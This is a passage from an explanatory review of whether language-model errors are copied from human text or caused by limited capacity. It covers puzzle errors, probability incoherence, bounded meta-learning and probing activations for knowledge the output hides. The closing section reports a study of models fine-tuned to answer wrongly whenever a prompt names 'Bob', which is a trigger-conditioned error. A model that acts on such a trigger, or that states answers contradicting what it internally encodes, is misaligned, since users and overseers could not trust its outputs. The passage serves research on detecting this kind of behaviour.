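Human errors also tended to follow simpler rules than the correct one. For puzzles with a hand-written correct program, the error programs were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones. The method can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers. It shortened those programs by 5%, which leaves about 14 percentage points that the method does not explain.

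They measured the same extra shortening for two models, one at three levels of effort, on puzzles where people and every model setting had made errors.

| Model and effort | Accuracy (%) | Extra shortening (points) | Errors from choosing the wrong feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25.0 | 29.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51.0 | 23.3 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72.3 | 18.6 | 61.6 |
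| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6 | 11.9 | 63.7 |

More reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 47 points with the same parameters, so a large share of its errors at low reasoning effort were capacity-limited. The remaining errors also followed more complete rules. One would expect this if the model accepts the first rule that seems good enough and needs more computation to find or check a better one. People with limited time and patience may do the same.

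The comparison between effort levels is less reliable because the researchers had to exclude wrong responses that were unfinished or contained no readable grid. These made up 411 of the 1,153 wrong responses at high effort but only 60 of 3,119 at low effort, so the high-effort figures describe a more selective group of errors. The model may also have learned different habits for each effort setting during fine-tuning, in which case the extra computation would not explain all of the change.

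Despite these similarities, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between human and model success rates was only 0.30–0.34, compared with 0.49–0.82 between model settings. Noise in the success rates lowers such correlations but is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Wrong rules with an added arithmetic step also made up a smaller share of human errors (about 5%) than of model errors (10–16%), while people more often left out a single drawing or colouring step. If the models had learned specific mistakes from human solutions, they should have failed on the same puzzles as people. They tended not to, so they could at most have picked up a general habit of settling for simple rules.

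### Whether better models err more like people

The studies seem to disagree about the effect of capability. Richardson and colleagues found that stronger models made a slightly larger share of human-like errors, while Studdiford and Lupyan found that the strongest models resembled people less. LeGris and colleagues found mixed evidence. They trained classifiers to distinguish human errors from model errors by the changes in the reconstructed programs. The classifiers could identify errors from the two model settings that were less accurate than people, but could not reliably identify errors from the two that were more accurate. However, even the more accurate settings had difficulty profiles that matched people's only weakly.

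Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. For example, a small model might get 60 questions out of 100 wrong and make a typical human mistake on 18 of them, while a large model gets 20 wrong and makes the human mistake on 10. Human-like mistakes are then 30% of the small model's errors and 50% of the large model's, although the large model makes fewer of them. A researcher who studies only the errors will call the large model more human, but one who compares accuracy question by question may well call it less human, because it correctly answers many questions that people miss.

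This cannot fully explain the result of Richardson and colleagues, because their stronger models were no more accurate on the 383 problems. However, those problems were all designed to produce a fallacy, and the trend was weak. Studdiford and Lupyan's results are stronger evidence on whether models resemble people, because they had human answers to the same questions. Models may resemble people most at moderate accuracy, when they understand a problem well enough to be misled by it but not well enough to avoid the mistake. Scores on misconception tests suggest a similar pattern, since they fell and then recovered as models got larger.

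### Model errors are less varied

A model could also make typical human errors without reproducing the variety of mistakes that people make. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 224 high-school students' answers to 14 maths problems with 224 answers from language models told to write as students. They converted each passage that contained errors into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

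The model errors formed tighter clusters than the students' errors. Their silhouette score, the measure of clustering used in the cross-tuning study, was 0.518, against 0.334 for the students. The average distance from an error to its nearest neighbours was 0.114 for models and 0.176 for students. In another analysis, the best fit was 27 clusters for the model errors and six broader clusters for the students' errors. The models seem to have repeated many distinct mistakes in much the same form, while the students' mistakes were less clearly separated from one another.

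A model that matched the frequencies of students' answers would produce errors as varied as theirs when sampled at temperature 1, so these models did not closely imitate real students. Their errors were not necessarily capacity-limited, however, because fine-tuning could have narrowed the range of answers, and longer reasoning can make wrong answers agree, as Althoubi found. Embeddings also reflect writing style, and a single instruction to write like a student may produce a uniform style. Mao and colleagues got the same result with a second embedding model, but that does not remove differences in style. The study used only 14 problems, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to other problems.

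### Why likeness does not identify the source

In the earlier card example, most people wrongly infer that a hand with an ace also has a queen. If a model gives the same answer, at least three explanations are possible.

| Explanation | Why the model answers "queen" | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Its corpus contains people's wrong answers to such problems | Correcting those answers |
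| Shared difficulty | The ace appears together with the queen in the premise, which makes the answer tempting | Changing how the problem presents the facts |
| Shared limits | Checking the other possibility takes more steps than the model uses | More reasoning before the answer |

In each case, the model and people miss the same item and give the same wrong answer, so kappa could be equally high in all three. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about correct output, using two sorting programs that work differently but always return the same list. They treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy.

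*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people and models on 160 problems about finding the best explanation for some facts. People were right 48.7% of the time on items that at least 75% of the models failed, and 84.6% of the time on items that at least 75% of the models got right. The correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.67 after controlling for problem length. The paper argues that the models had not memorised the items, since they would then have got nearly all of them right. The strong similarity could still arise because the models learned human habits of reasoning or because the same items are hard for any reasoner.

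Changing the problem or the amount of reasoning does not fully separate inherited errors from capacity-limited ones either. People infer the queen less often when they hear about the ace first, so a model that perfectly imitated human answers would also improve when the premises are reversed. More reasoning could also correct a copied error if the training data contained the right method as well as the wrong answer. In the 2023 experiments of Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, telling GPT-4 to reason step by step removed 8 of 19 fallacies. This shows that the model could avoid those fallacies, but not why it committed them at first.

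Model errors that differ from human errors may still come from the training data. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested 100 people and several language models on real riddles and on questions that look like riddles but have a plain, literal answer. Of the models' errors on the literal questions, 90.8% came from looking for a clever answer. People tended to make the opposite mistake, and 57.6% of their errors on real riddles came from reading them too literally. Most riddles in a training corpus presumably have clever answers, so the models may have learned their mistake from text that is correct but doesn't apply to the literal questions.

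The clearest way to test whether a network's errors are copied from people is to train a network without human-written text. Such a network can still make human-like errors, but it cannot have copied them from people's writing.

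## Human-like errors in networks that never read human text

Exact reasoning about probabilities can take more time or memory than people have, so a shortcut that sometimes fails may be the best use of their limited resources. Psychologists call this idea resource-rational analysis. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes limits on computation as part of the problem to be solved, not as departures from rationality. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) applies the idea to language models and argues that they share cognitive biases with people because both face similar computational constraints. If so, a network trained only on correct, machine-generated problems should make human-like errors when it has too little capacity.

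### Ignoring the base rate

Suppose that 10% of the parts from a factory are faulty, and that a test flags 80% of the faulty parts and 20% of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged part is faulty is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

People often get such problems wrong in one of two ways. In base-rate neglect, they underweight how rare faults are. *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015) points out that in the extreme case they treat both possibilities as equally likely before seeing the test result, which here gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. In conservatism, they react too weakly to the evidence. Someone who gave the test result half its proper weight (on the log-odds scale) would answer 18%.

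In *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2020), Dasgupta and colleagues trained a network on probability problems and varied its number of hidden units. According to the review *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the network showed both conservatism and base-rate neglect when it had only one hidden unit. The biases also depended on the problems it was trained on.

The training problems could matter if, for example, a network has room to use either the base rate or the test result, but not both.

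| Training problems | Correct using only the base rate | Correct using only the test |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates of 10% or 90%, tests 60% reliable | 90% | 60% |
| Base rates of 40% or 60%, tests 90% reliable | 60% | 90% |

A network trained on the first set does best by relying on the base rate, so it would give a flagged part a 10% chance of being faulty. A network trained on the second set does best by relying on the test, so it would answer 80%. Both errors are capacity-limited, because a larger network could use both numbers. The training data contain neither error, but they determine which one the network makes.

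Too little training might have a similar effect. *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* proposes this as a possible reason why people and monkeys made imperfect inferences when they sorted stimuli into arbitrary categories.

### Shortcuts for choosing between two options

In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) compared a network whose parameters could hold only a limited amount of information with a network without that limit. Each task consisted of ten choices between two options, each with four numerical features. After every choice, the network received feedback on which option had the higher hidden score, a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The weights changed from task to task, so the network had to estimate them from the feedback.

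Training minimised the sum

log loss + λ × description length

where the description length is the number of bits needed to specify the network's parameters. With λ at zero there is no penalty. With λ above zero, the network keeps only the information that improves its predictions enough to justify the cost. Binz and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of problem.

| What the network could rely on | Strategy of the limited network |
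|---|---|
| The features came in order of importance | Used only the most important feature |
| Higher values always counted in an option's favour | Gave all features equal weight |
| Neither | Gave the features different weights |

Psychologists had already proposed the first two strategies as descriptions of human decisions. Both can lead to picking the worse option. Suppose the true weights are 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and option A differs from option B by +0.5, −0.9, −0.6 and −0.4 on the four features. The weighted sum is 0.75 − 0.72 − 0.24 − 0.08 = −0.29, so B is better, but someone using only the most important feature would choose A.

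The unlimited network tended to use the same shortcuts early in a task, when it had seen few results. Later it usually combined the features with different weights. Since both networks trained on the same problems, the penalty must have caused the limited network to keep using the shortcuts, so the resulting errors are capacity-limited. The unlimited network used shortcuts early on because it had seen too few results to estimate four separate weights.

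Binz and colleagues then gave people the same kinds of task, presented as sports contests between aliens. In the first experiment, 28 students saw the features in order of importance and chose correctly 68% of the time, which was within the range of the one-feature strategy and below that of an ideal observer. Across three experiments, most people used the strategy that the limited network had found for the same kind of problem. To compare models with people, the researchers fitted λ to the human choices, so the theory predicted which shortcut people would use but not how limited they would be.

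### A model trained only on arithmetic

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained Arithmetic-GPT, a small language model with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations and nothing else. An equation such as "0.5*100=+50" gives the expected value of a 50% chance of winning 100.

People don't choose between gambles by expected value alone. Prospect theory, a leading account of such choices, replaces each probability p with a decision weight

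w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

An early experiment estimated γ at 0.61 for gains, which means that a 5% chance counts as about 13%.

Zhu and colleagues compared two distributions of numbers. In the uniform distribution, every probability from 0 to 1 and every amount from 0 to 300 was equally likely. The "ecological" distribution followed the frequencies of everyday life, so small amounts were much more common than large ones, and about half the probabilities were below 5% or above 95%. They also made a version of each dataset in which the signs of the answers were random.

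They then froze the network and fed it the calculations for gambles that people had faced in earlier experiments. They used its activations to predict how often people chose each gamble. The table shows the share of variation in human choices that each method explained on two datasets.

| Method | Larger dataset (%) | Smaller dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological | 70.8 | 65.5 |
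| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform | 69.3 | 63.2 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological, random signs | 61.4 | 33.8 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform, random signs | 57.5 | 37.9 |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0 | 28.4 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, activations | 66.2 | 55.7 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, its own choices | 14.2 | 8.3 |
| Prospect theory | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6 | 43.9 |

Learning correct arithmetic mattered far more than learning from realistic numbers. Random signs lowered scores by 9 to 32 points, while the ecological distribution raised them by only about 2. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the human experiments may have covered too narrow a range of numbers to show a larger difference. In one of two further datasets, which covered choices between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, the uniform version did slightly better.

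These figures do not show that Arithmetic-GPT makes human errors, because the network never chose a gamble. The researchers instead fitted human choices with a regression that could weight each of several hundred activations. The untrained network's scores show that fitting alone explains some of the variation. LLaMA-3's activations predicted human choices well even though its own choices matched them poorly.

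A second analysis gives better evidence of human-like distortion. Zhu and colleagues reduced the activations for each probability to a single number and plotted these numbers against the true probabilities. For the ecological network, the best-fitting γ was 0.58, so a 5% chance would count as about 14%. The networks trained on other distributions, and LLaMA-3, showed fewer human-like distortions. The ecological network matched people less closely on loss aversion, scoring 1.4 compared with a typical human estimate of 2.25.

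The ecological network was not trained on human text, but its training data came partly from people. Its probabilities followed the frequencies of English phrases that describe probability, and its amounts followed debits from UK bank accounts, so the network learned from human data which numbers are common. It seems to have learned to distinguish extreme probabilities more finely than middling ones, and people may have learned the same from similar experience. This distortion is not a data-inherited error, because the equations in the data are correct and a network that imitated them perfectly would calculate correctly. However, the form of the distortion does come from the data, and an experimenter could change it by changing how often each number occurs while keeping every equation correct.

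### Probability judgments that do not add up

Large language models have read plenty of human text, so copying is harder to rule out. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They asked for each probability separately. The rules of probability require that

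P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

because "A or B" covers every case of A plus the cases of B without A. The models' answers deviated from zero in the same way as people's. When a rule had equal numbers of plus and minus terms, the total was usually close to zero. The deviation grew as the plus terms outnumbered the minus terms.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this pattern with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. A person asked about rain brings N imagined days to mind, counts the rainy ones and then adjusts the result towards 50%. If θ is the person's underlying belief and b is the strength of the adjustment, the average judgment is

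(N · θ + b) / (N + 2b)

With N = 10 and b = 1, coherent beliefs lead to incoherent answers:

| Event | Underlying belief | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.40 | 0.417 |
| Cold and not rainy | 0.20 | 0.250 |
| Rainy or cold | 0.60 | 0.583 |

The beliefs satisfy the rule, since 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = 0. The judgments give 0.417 + 0.250 − 0.583 ≈ 0.083, or b / (N + 2b). The theory also predicts that repeated answers vary most when their average is near 50%, and the models showed this pattern too.

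Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that training to predict the next word leads a model to do something similar implicitly. Their mathematical argument assumes that the order of words in a prompt does not matter, which they acknowledge may not strictly hold. Their results also fit a rival theory, in which people misread some of their samples. If each sample has a probability d of being misread, the average judgment is (1 − 2d) · θ + d, which equals the sampler's when d = b / (N + 2b).

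Imitation could produce the same averages. If people's stated probabilities are pulled towards 50%, a model that copies them will break the same rules by the same amount. All four models learned from human text, so their similarity does not show that the training objective caused the pattern.

### Telling sampling from imitation

The most direct test would be to train a network on machine-generated records of events, with no human estimates of probability, and see whether its answers still deviated as people's do. Another test would be to enlarge a network while keeping its training data fixed. If the deviations come from sampling, they should shrink towards zero as the network's approximation improves, whereas if they come from imitation, they should move towards the human level. In Zhu and Griffiths's experiments, the larger models in both families were less incoherent, which favours the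 sampling account, though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in more than size.

A model that copied people should also reproduce the range of their answers. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that even the pooled answers of several models matched the distribution of human judgments less closely than one group of people matched another. As with the students' maths errors, this is evidence against close imitation, but later training could also explain the mismatch.

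Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, asked Gemma-2-9b for quick judgments about dice. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the model's sums were off by 0.13 on average. Random scatter could explain this, since with N = 10 and b = 1 the sampler's sums would miss by roughly 0.12 to 0.15 for probabilities between 20% and 80%. The pull towards 50% can't, because it raises one judgment as much as it lowers the other. The model became more accurate and more coherent when it saw both questions together and could reason before answering, so its quick answers were not the best it could do.

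A model can also copy correct answers from its training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI decision model, on a well-known problem that asks whether a person is more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The combination can't be more likely than the job alone. Jev answered the original problem correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times. Discussions of the original problem usually explain the answer, so Jev may have learned it from them.

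### Recent models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a different rule. In one problem, several news sources report on whether a factory will close, and the model has to judge from their past reports which sources are careful. The correct probabilities are 25.8% that a certain source is careful, 11.4% that the factory will close if it is, and 37.4% if it is not. The overall probability of closure must then be

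0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 30.7%

Potash asked the model for each probability separately and compared its direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The table gives the differences in log-odds. Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. A positive lean means the direct answers were higher on average than the implied ones.

| Model | Average size of difference | Lean | Reasoning tokens per answer |
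|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

The two best models were coherent to within 2 percentage points on average, so learning from human text does not make incoherence inevitable. But unlike in the weather experiment, the problems supplied all the relevant evidence, and the models could reason before answering.

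When Potash put the same question in three wordings, the models reasoned longer with one wording but were no more coherent. This would count against the sampling account if longer reasoning amounted to drawing more samples, but nobody has shown that it does.

The direction of the differences is harder to reconcile with either account. For a problem with two possible states, such as a careful or a careless source, the sampler formula implies an average difference of

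[N · b / (N + 2b)²] · (2θ − θ₁ − θ₂)

where θ is the overall probability and θ₁ and θ₂ are the probabilities in each state. The first factor is always positive, so the sign depends on the question and not on how many samples a model draws. Yet on one set of questions about multi-part claims, DeepSeek's direct answers were 0.19 too high on average and Gemini's were 0.32 too low. Copying a shared human bias would not produce opposite errors either. The two models may have started from different beliefs, since these questions described the evidence in words such as "usually". Potash suggests that the incoherence comes from each model's own training, but the test can't show which part of the training is responsible.

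## Looking for the correct answer inside the model

A language model may answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia even though its activations encode the correct answer, Canberra. In that case the network had enough capacity to learn the fact, so its error must have another cause. Researchers usually look for such information with probes.

### How a probe works

Training a probe to judge answers takes four steps:

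1. Collect questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and label the answers.
2. Run the model on each question and answer, and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last token. This gives a list h of a few thousand numbers.
3. Fit a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum w · h + b is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
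4. Test the probe on questions about other facts.

Experimenters often train one probe per layer and pick the best layer using a separate set of questions, because picking it using the test questions would inflate the result. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

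Suppose a model says the capital of Australia is Sydney, but a probe ranks Canberra above Sydney. The network had then stored or computed the right answer by the probed layer, so a plain lack of capacity doesn't explain the error. The model may have copied the error from training text that calls Sydney the capital, but fine-tuning that rewards agreeable answers could also produce it, as could correct text that often mentions Sydney and Australia together.

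### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe has parameters of its own, so it can learn things that the network has not. Suppose the activations store the numbers 3 and 2, but the network never adds them. Addition is a weighted sum, so a linear probe with enough training examples can still output 5. An experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the network had computed the answer.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the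 real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The larger probe is barely better at the real task but far better at memorising random labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a probe with low selectivity may have used irrelevant features. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

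A control probe has to be able to use the same shortcut that the real probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

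Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, although the paper's other tests suggested that this probe was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. Random labels would also fail to expose the probe that adds 3 and 2, because no weighted sum fits them. A better check for that probe is to train it on an untrained network or an early layer, where the numbers are present but the network has done little with them.

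### Answers that rank first but never appear

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much more a model's activations reveal about facts than its outputs do. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1, and had another language model grade them. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where it was missing from these answers.

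They define knowledge of a fact as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

The score can be external or internal. The external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, were the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe.

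One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are Gemma's scores for six answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
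| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranks three pairs correctly, so K is 0.375. P(True) ranks five correctly, and the probe ranks all eight. K depends only on the order, so the probe's K is 1 even though it gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being right. The error probably comes from correct text about BMW's engine, so the model could make this mistake without having read a false statement about the bus.

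The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Counting only the cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1% lowers this figure to 7.2%.

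This limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly, and using the probe to pick the best sampled answer raised accuracy to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mainly on questions that the model could answer. A probe trained on whatever the model said might learn to detect whether the model was guessing, which would not help it choose between answers to the same question. But their training set may have introduced another shortcut. The right answers were greedy outputs that matched the reference wording exactly, and the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odder text. The probe, unlike the external scores, was trained on these answers, so it could have learned to prefer well-formed names. The reference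 answers added later have that form.

### A threshold that hides the verdict

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examines how much of the gap between a model's knowledge and its output can be closed without looking inside the model. Qwen3-0.6B was given 1,200 sets of premises, each with a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were invalid because of a single change in meaning, such as an added negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe trained on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested on the one left out, with each structure left out in turn, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

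Most of this information had already reached the output. Before choosing a word, a model computes a score for each option, and it answers YES whenever the margin is positive:

margin = score for YES − score for NO

The margin alone had an AUC of 0.887. It was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it was positive for all 1,200 items, and its mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model outputs YES for all four because their margins are above 0, but a threshold of 4 would classify them all correctly.

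Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%, about three-quarters of the way to the probe's 89.8%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4% by moving the average margin close to zero, while leaving the order of the items largely intact. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, so the extra computation probably did more than correct the threshold.

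A shift of this kind could also explain the abrupt changes in accuracy on Modus Tollens. Villuri and colleagues found that, across 90 combinations of model and prompt wording, accuracy was strongly correlated with how far the average margin lay from zero (rank correlation −0.93).

The larger models had less need of a new threshold:

| Measure | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
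| Model's own answers, accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Margin with fitted threshold, accuracy (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model did worse than the middle one mainly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy might have mistaken the lower score for inverse scaling.

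The small model already leaned towards YES after pretraining, so the lean does not come from fine-tuning on human preferences. If it came from the pretraining text, the pretrained 4-billion-parameter model should lean the same way, but its average margin was close to zero. Assuming both models trained on similar text, the error counts as capacity-limited. Yet the small model already separated most valid conclusions from invalid ones. The placement of the threshold improved most with size.

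### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model's answers are no better than chance.

| Case | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What should repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold, or a prompt that shifts the margin |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Only a method that uses the activations |
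| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither, since there is no verdict to recover |

The small model's logic errors are mostly miscalibration, with a little concealment. But the probe may have responded to plausibility as well as logic, because some invalid conclusions sound implausible. When the experimenters removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. On invalid conclusions that swapped the roles of two things without changing the words, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the probe detected something about the argument itself.

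A maze task prevented probes from using an answer's plausibility to predict whether it was correct. An ant started at the origin and made moves such as "3 units left", and the model had to say whether a proposed final position was correct. Every wrong position was the correct one for another path with the same number of moves, so a probe given only the position did no better than chance, with an AUC of exactly 0.500.

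The small model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, close to the "absent" case. For paths of two or three moves, the margin had 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the model held some information about the correct answer that did not reach the output. A model with 1.7 billion parameters had a margin AUC of 0.799 on the maze task, which suggests that the small model's errors were partly capacity-limited. The probe's low score on long paths is good evidence that the computation failed, but not proof, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

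When models write their own answers, a probe can rely on even simpler cues. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions and trained a simple classifier on ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict marking, this classifier had an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the activations. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so a reader could spot most wrong answers without understanding them. Marking answers by keywords worsened the problem, because the marks then depended partly on wording that the probe could detect.

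Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their threshold result does not apply directly to *Inside-Out*, because K depends on the order of answers to the same question, which a different threshold would not change, and because the probe beat P(True), which is itself an output score. Length is also a weaker clue to the right answer when answers are short names than when they are written conclusions. Prompt wording more plausibly explains part of the gap between the probe and P(True). Gekhman and colleagues had their models choose between the letters A and B, and Villuri and colleagues found that using letters could almost completely reverse the 4-billion-parameter model's margin (to an AUC of 0.03). A better prompt might have raised P(True) and narrowed the gap.

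### Testing for stored facts without a probe

Developers of the largest commercial models rarely let outsiders see the activations. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested such models by recreating the context in which they probably learned a fact. They gave each model the Wikipedia text leading up to each of 2,150 facts. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could then supply it in most of its attempts, and as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two of them with the fact reversed. For example, a model might be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig there.

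GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning first, failed to recall 25–33% of them. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. The definitions widen the gap, because one success is enough to count a fact as encoded and one failed question is enough to count it as not recalled. The best models encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but the difference in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points, so many of their errors on rare facts are not data-gap errors. Calderon and colleagues also suggest that some of the knowledge found with probes is not hidden, since the right prompt might bring it out.

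*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models a smaller hint, the first token of the right answer, and let them continue. On answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, and 40–50% in all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected a similar proportion of them.

The first token also narrows down the options, so a correct completion could partly be a guess. To check this, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and were equally probable beforehand. The models were more confident when continuing from the correct ones. Reasoning without any hint also fixed most of the errors that the first token had corrected. In those cases, the model had the answer and lacked only the computation to retrieve it.

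### Models trained to make errors on cue

In the experiments described so far, nobody knew for certain where the errors came from. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created errors with a known source. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models on 12 sets of questions. The labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and systematically wrong when it contained Bob. For addition problems, for instance, the Bob labels treat a sum as correct when its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78.

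Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the right answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob, where the two differ. Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Someone who tested only a late layer could therefore have concluded that the model did not contain the correct answer.

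To measure success, they compared each probe with a floor, the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and a ceiling, the AUC of a probe trained and tested on prompts with Alice:

share of gap recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the experimenters trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, the best AUC was 0.79, which is about three-quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87.

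These errors are data-inherited by design, yet a probe could still recover the right answer from the model. A probe could also recover the right answer from Villuri and colleagues' small model, whose errors came from a misplaced threshold. Because a probe gives much the same result in both cases, it can't identify the source of an error.

Some of Bob's errors almost guarantee this result, because a network has to work out a sum before it can raise the first digit by one. Other errors don't depend on the correct answer. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob answers according to whether it lies east of Greenwich. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on the hemisphere questions, even in the harder test, compared with 81% for addition.

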